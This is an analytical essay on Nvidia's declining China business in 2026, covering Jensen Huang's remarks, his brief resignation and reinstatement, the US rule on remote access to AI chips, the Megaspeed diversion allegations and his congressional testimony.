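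Headlines changed the apparent cause in a similar way. In June the Associated Press published a report from Hong Kong on Nvidia's decline in China. ABC News ran it under a headline about sales stalling while local chipmakers took the lead, without assigning blame. The full headline of a ChinaTechNews repost, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), continues "as US export controls boost local chipmakers". In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Компанія Huawei витісняє Nvidia з китайського ринку чипів для ШІ* (2026) summarised the same report under a headline saying that Huawei was pushing Nvidia out. This reverses Huang's account, in which Nvidia "evacuated" the market and Huawei grew because Nvidia had left.

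### Whether the trip failed

Much of the Asian coverage reworks a few reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and CNBC, so several articles with the same interpretation may represent one journalist's view. This matters most for the idea that Huang's trip failed, which the Associated Press stated most clearly. In a June report, the agency described the crowd that gathered as Huang ate noodles in Beijing, then said that his celebrity "has not translated into success" in selling advanced chips there. It also quoted its own June interview with Huang, in which he called Chinese competitors "giants", to show that he accepted the loss.

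The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews drew a similar contrast after the September dinner. Its *川習會晶片議題神隱！黃仁勳坐主桌卻等嘸表態* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, said that the chip issue was absent from the summit and that Huang sat at the head table but waited in vain for a statement.

The Beijing trip had produced no H200 sales by the time Huang spoke to CNBC on 20 May, but he would probably have said much the same without it. He had been putting Nvidia's market share at zero for months before the trip. If the trip explained his remark, he should have sounded gloomier afterwards, but three days after the summit he told Bloomberg Television that the market would open over time.

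The Associated Press's own account also suggests that Nvidia had missed its chance in China months before the trip. American export controls held up the H200 at first, and by the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips.

Whether the trip was a failure also depends on what Huang or Trump asked for. It would be fair to call it one if they requested approval for particular H200 purchases and Xi refused. The lack of an immediate sale is weak evidence of failure if Huang went mainly to keep up relations with Chinese officials. Trump said the purchases "did come up", but neither government has published a request or an answer.

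### Huang as a bargaining chip

On 13 May, Semafor quoted an unnamed former legislator in Taiwan who thought Trump wanted Huang at "the table to be [a] bargaining chip". Semafor itself suggested that Huang's late inclusion could point to a deal to end the impasse over chip sales. Both predictions came before Trump and Xi had met and a week before Huang's remark.

The bargaining-chip idea makes sense only if Beijing wanted what Huang had to sell and Washington was still withholding it. The H200 met neither condition in May 2026, because the United States had already licensed sales to around ten Chinese companies and China was keeping the chips out. Trump could have offered Blackwell chips instead, or easier terms for the H200, but Greer said that export controls had not come up at the meeting.

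Trump promised to ask Xi to "open up" China to the executives travelling with him, who included Huang. He was therefore seeking a favour for Huang, and might have had to give up something else to get it. This differs from using Huang's company to extract concessions from China.

The best evidence for the legislator's view came in September, when Lutnick said that Trump had offered to sell China some chips. But Lutnick may have meant the H200 decision of December 2025, which Trump announced without holding a summit or taking Huang to Beijing. A record of American negotiators tying chip sales to a specific Chinese concession, such as purchases of farm goods, would confirm the legislator's view. Huang's last-minute invitation suggests that they had not planned to link the two.

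### Whether Huang was putting pressure on Washington

None of the known Asian articles argues that Huang made the May remark to pressure the US government. 凤凰网 and 劉 come closest by presenting him as a persistent critic of export controls. The American outlet eWeek had done so on 22 May, when it described his account of Huawei's growth as a direct consequence of Washington's limits.

The order of events is consistent with this interpretation, since Blackwell was still off limits in May and Congress was considering bills to tighten the controls.

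His wording also gives it some support. If he had only wanted to explain a forecast to investors, he could have said that China was not approving imports, which was the immediate obstacle. Two days earlier, he had said that the decision lay with the Chinese government. Yet in the sentences CNBC quoted, he said Nvidia had "evacuated" the market, which draws attention to the side that made it leave. But "expect nothing" was ordinary advice to shareholders on results day, and no political motive is needed to explain it.

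Comparing what Huang told different audiences would help separate the two motives. If he blamed Washington before American politicians and Beijing before investors, he would appear to be tailoring his explanation to each. The evidence so far is mixed. He criticised American policy both on a think tank's podcast and to investors at Citadel Securities, and he made his remark about the Chinese government's choice to Bloomberg's business audience. The Beijing trip adds little evidence either way, because he had already spoken of "conceding an entire market" on the podcast before he went.

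### Whether Beijing's self-reliance had succeeded

Other writers saw Nvidia's decline as a success for China's policy of making its own chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, published by the South China Morning Post on 25 June, expected the two firms to dominate China's AI server market, with "geopolitics and self-reliance" hastening Nvidia's retreat. Four days later the Associated Press quoted He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China now believed it could supply itself, InternetUA reported. Chinese commentary returned to the theme after Huang resigned in November, for instance in 快科技 (2026), *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击*. In December the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, declared that the United States could not stop China's technology, according to Binh An (2026), in *Thời báo Hoàn Cầu Trung Quốc*.

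This view is older than the trip and the remark. Huang had also visited Beijing in July 2025, when Washington was about to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* collected comments that Chinese readers left under news posts and blogs at the time. One wrote that China "should reject NVIDIA and go all-in on our own chips". Another thought the United States had loosened the ban only because domestic chips had caught up with the H20, and was now dumping weak chips cheaply. Anonymous comments are poor evidence of what most Chinese people thought, but they show that some people already saw Huang's visits this way ten months before he went with Trump. In May, on the day the delegation landed, Semafor relayed a similar point from the New York Times, that Chinese companies' growing use of domestic chips signalled to Washington that the curbs had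 not derailed China's AI.

The timing fits this explanation better than the idea of a failed trip. Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20 in 2025 and blocking the H200 in January 2026, long before Huang joined the delegation. This explanation also accounts for Xi's lack of interest at the summit in easier access to American chips.

But keeping Nvidia out does not show that China has replaced it. If Chinese chips had made Nvidia unnecessary, buyers would choose them even when the H200 was available. Beijing partly tested this from July, when it let some companies buy limited numbers of H200s, and buyers evidently still wanted them. IDC's figures for the first half of the year also suggest that Nvidia had not been replaced, since it outsold Huawei in China despite obstacles from both governments.

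Orders would be a stronger test of which chip companies prefer if Huawei had chips to spare and Beijing let companies choose freely, but neither was true in 2026. Chinese factories were running near capacity, so a company that bought an H200 may have had no Ascend chip to buy instead, and its order is weak evidence of which one it would have preferred.

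## How the events of November 2026 changed the weight of Huang's argument

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of extramarital affairs. One reported affair was with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean data-centre company Megaspeed, whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "purely unsubstantiated", and Ng noted the day after the resignation that US officials had provided no evidence. By 24 November there was also a press report that the United States had tracked Alice Huang's contacts with a Chinese spy agency, listed in The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this account of evidence as they could a published document.

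### Eleven days without Huang

NVIDIA gave no reason for the resignation in its announcement. It made finance chief Colette Kress interim chief executive, appointed Harvey Jones as the board's first chair, and began looking for a permanent successor. Shares in Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai fell the next day because investors feared tighter American controls.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, which took effect on 19 November. Trump was leaving for Asia as the rule came out. He met Xi in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The timing is surprising, because Reuters had reported in June that Washington was holding back more than 100 additions to its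 trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

Trump publicly backed Huang's return and phoned him twice while he was out of the job. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Vice-President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board. Jones had said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, but *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the board reinstated him within days. Huang became chief executive again on 23 November, 11 days after he left.

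Nvidia's board said senior US officials had given it information that made it confident Huang's return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). The government knows far more about Chinese intelligence than a company board. But the officials worked for a president who wanted Huang back, so their assurance is weaker evidence than an independent inquiry would be.

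### What the November rule restricts

Remote access let Chinese companies use chips they could not import. Selling to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already required an American licence, so another company usually bought the chips. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, would keep the chips there and rent time on them to a Chinese company, whose engineers sent their data and programs over the network and received a trained model in return.

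Suppose this Malaysian operator now wants to buy more Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Hong Kong, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the location of the ultimate parent company also counts. ByteDance therefore cannot avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore.

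"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that officials also use to sort individual chips. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is then

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

That is small by industry standards. Chinese firms were expected to have overseas access to the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026, and the H100 is about as fast as the H200. To stay under the threshold, they would have to spread that computing power over some 1,300 separate data centres, which could not share resources over a network because the rule would then count their chips together. Training a large model requires many chips working together, so chips divided this way would be little use for that.

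The operator also can't get round the rule by buying the chips for a European customer and later renting them to ByteDance, because the change of use itself requires a licence. If it was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule appeared, it has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. This could matter a good deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

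A second requirement applies even if the operator has no Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials see a risk of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

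Parts of the rule may still change. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also says the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies are contestable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the bureau's press release (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

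This was bad news for Nvidia, whose lobbying had relied on Huang's access to Trump and on frequent contact with Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. The Megaspeed scandal probably helped move the decision elsewhere, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was publicly criticising Commerce over it at the time. But it is unlikely to be the only cause, because Congress was already considering a bill on remote access, and Morrison Foerster writes that parts of the rule were generally expected.

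### How Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance responded

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to computing power "sets everyone back in China". The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Both were speaking to shareholders, so it was convenient to blame a foreign government for delays, but they also had reason not to exaggerate problems that could lower their share prices.

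Kok and colleagues report that, before ByteDance said anything in public, bankers paused work on the $480 million loan for the Malaysian data centre that was to serve the company. Even at $60,000 a chip, twice the illustrative price used for the H200 above, that loan would pay for 8,000 chips, more than ten times the threshold. At least two of Nvidia's server partners also suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

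The rule therefore also threatens the overseas sales that Nvidia still had when Huang told investors in May to expect nothing from China.

### Megaspeed and the diversion of Nvidia chips

Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia technology for data centres in South-east Asia that served Chinese clients. Alibaba was its main customer and financial backer, according to The Straits Times' *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang's testimony* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Nvidia's sales team appears to have introduced Alice Huang to Alibaba in 2022.

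US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted some of those chips to China. The company says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Liang (2026) notes in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that Singapore is also investigating.

The public evidence grew in late November. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had links to a data-centre campus in China, and that regulatory filings placed smuggled Nvidia chips there. A company controlled by Alice Huang reportedly owns at least some of them (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). The New York Times found that at least three companies in China with ties to her obtained restricted Nvidia chips. These findings suggest that people around Megaspeed had access to diverted chips, but investigators still have to establish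 whether those chips came from Megaspeed's own purchases.

On 23 November, the day Huang got his job back, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to deal with them and will probably not get one. These were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked why it had taken so long, and Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the department's investigation.

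Nvidia's conduct may prove more damaging to Huang than Megaspeed's. Deutscher writes that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after putting it on an internal "block list". By comparison, the licensed H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent may have been worth about $600 million. Nvidia may have blocked Megaspeed for a reason other than suspected diversion, such as late payment, but Huang told Congress he did not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

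### What Huang conceded in Congress

Members of two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later.

Huang conceded to the Senate committee that diversion happens, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In March 2025 he had reportedly told Congress that there was no evidence of diversion. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic representative from New York, said Huang had now admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China this way.

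Huang conceded less about Megaspeed, though his wording became more cautious. In October 2025, Nvidia said it had confirmed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. A year later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "studied" Megaspeed's use of its chips "and counted every one". In his prepared remarks to the House, he said Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had seen the recent reports and wanted "to get to the bottom of this".

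Huang's claim in October that every chip had been counted fits badly with what he told the House in December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. A count of the chips in a data centre can reveal missing ones only if someone compares it with the number delivered. Others at Nvidia may have made that comparison, and Huang repeatedly referred questions about Megaspeed to the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. Even so, Huang could not give the House the most important figure in a check he had vouched for.

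Senators also raised the use of chips in Singapore by people in China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained in his opening statement about reports that Chinese developers used advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In 2025, Nvidia had defended Megaspeed's business as a "small commercial cloud" of a kind that US rules allowed. Huang did not discuss remote access in his written statement. At the hearing he admitted to "leakages" of chips to China, but Toh (2026), in *Singapore Highlighted in US Senate Grilling of Jensen Huang*, judged that the exact role of South-east Asian data centres remained unclear.

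Huang's tone on legislation became much more accommodating. In September, Nvidia was lobbying to remove or weaken the chip provisions in the defence bill. In December, he wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility "is to comply fully", whatever the outcome. He told the House that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026). But he did not endorse any of the pending bills in his Senate statement, and Nvidia could still lobby against them while promising to comply if they passed.

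Two passages in the statement do make opposition harder. Huang wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. This is close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which he had opposed. He also wrote that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. The chip industry objects that the Chip Security Act would require unproven features for tracking chips. Nvidia could still argue that its own system should remain voluntary, but it will be harder for the company to claim that no such technology is ready to use.

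### Commentary in China, Singapore and Vietnam

Chinese officials treated the scandal as an excuse for restrictions that Washington wanted anyway. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said on 12 November that the United States should stop inventing spy stories "as a pretext for imposing technology blockades". The rule filed four days later seemed to prove her right about the timing, although American concern about remote access predated the scandal. The state newspaper Global Times said Huang's departure showed that national security concerns were increasingly constraining business decisions about China.

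Scholars in China expected his fall to matter less than American policy. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Ng that tighter controls would strengthen those in China who prefer domestic chips, and so benefit Chinese chipmakers. Huang has made the same argument to Washington for years. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was more cautious about the timing, saying that China could not match Nvidia, TSMC or the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix in the short term, however determined it was.

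In Singapore, the economist Tan Kong Yam said the main lesson for China was that it "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". Kok and colleagues concluded that China's AI industry could no longer rely on Huang, even after his return. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, expected Nvidia to concentrate on compliance so that nobody could again accuse it of being too close to China. If Chen is right, Huang has lost some of his freedom to argue for Chinese customers, even though he has kept his job.

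When Huang resigned, the Singaporean telecoms company Singtel said that its chip supply and partnerships were unaffected. The new rule threatens such companies more than Nvidia's change of chief executive does, since exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singaporean buyers.

Vietnamese coverage focused more on Huang and Trump. GenK's headline on the resignation included the words "the whole world is sad", and VnExpress explained why Trump had stepped in to "rescue" Huang. Binh An's December article covered the policy dispute, but it relayed the Global Times's opinion, so it is poor evidence of what people in Vietnam think of chip controls.

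### Whether the affair discredits the case for chip sales

Two days before Huang resigned, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) that everything he had been pitching had "gone out the window". Thorbecke argued that self-interest had once easily explained his advocacy, but that the explanation had become "a lot murkier". The column is about Huang's power to persuade and expressly leaves open whether he was right. Its prediction about his persuasiveness held up well in Congress, where John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said Huang's credibility on national security had taken "a serious hit", according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026).

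*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), shows Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, making a more serious charge at the Senate hearing. After Huang denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information, Gallego replied that spies also influence their targets and said Huang was seeing her while he lobbied Congress. If she did influence him, Huang could have served Chinese interests without giving her any documents.

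It is hard to see what such influence would have added, since the billions of dollars Nvidia stood to earn from Chinese customers are enough to explain why Huang wanted to sell to them. AMD sought similar sales, and Trump administration officials made much the same case for them. Even if someone did plant the idea in Huang's head, that would explain why he believed it but not whether it was true, and judging the claim by its origin would be the genetic fallacy.

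Readers can check much of Huang's case for chip sales without trusting him, because research firms estimate market shares and analysts report how busy Chinese factories are. The events of November added evidence on both sides. Lau's and Wu's warnings suggest that American restrictions do slow Chinese AI, which counts against Huang's claim that controls are futile. But the same restrictions are turning domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese companies, as he predicted.

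Huang's word matters more for the safeguards in the H200 licences. Officials cannot inspect every data centre, so they rely on Nvidia to know its customers and report what it finds. Megaspeed is direct evidence that Nvidia did this poorly. A legislator could accept everything Huang says about Huawei and still refuse to allow sales on these terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, took roughly this approach at the hearing, saying that the main questions were about profit and national security, not Huang's private life.

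Huang also weakened his claim that Nvidia educates governments when he admitted in his Senate statement that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. He still knows as much as anyone about chips and what developers want from them, but his admission gives officials reason to doubt his guidance on how China's government might obtain or use the chips.

Smuggling supports Huang's claim that Chinese developers would buy from Nvidia again if they could, because people pay smugglers for Nvidia chips only if they cannot get enough of something as good at home. It also suggests that some chips would get past a ban. Supporters of controls can answer that smuggled chips are expensive and hard to get in large numbers, and that smuggling is a reason for better enforcement.

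Huang's standing with Trump seems to have survived, but Trump's support helps him less than it did in 2025. The Treasury and the National Security Council have bypassed Commerce officials to write a chip rule, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Ricketts also wants to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The Democrats will control the House in January, and Hakeem Jeffries, their choice for Speaker, has indicated that Huang will have to testify again.
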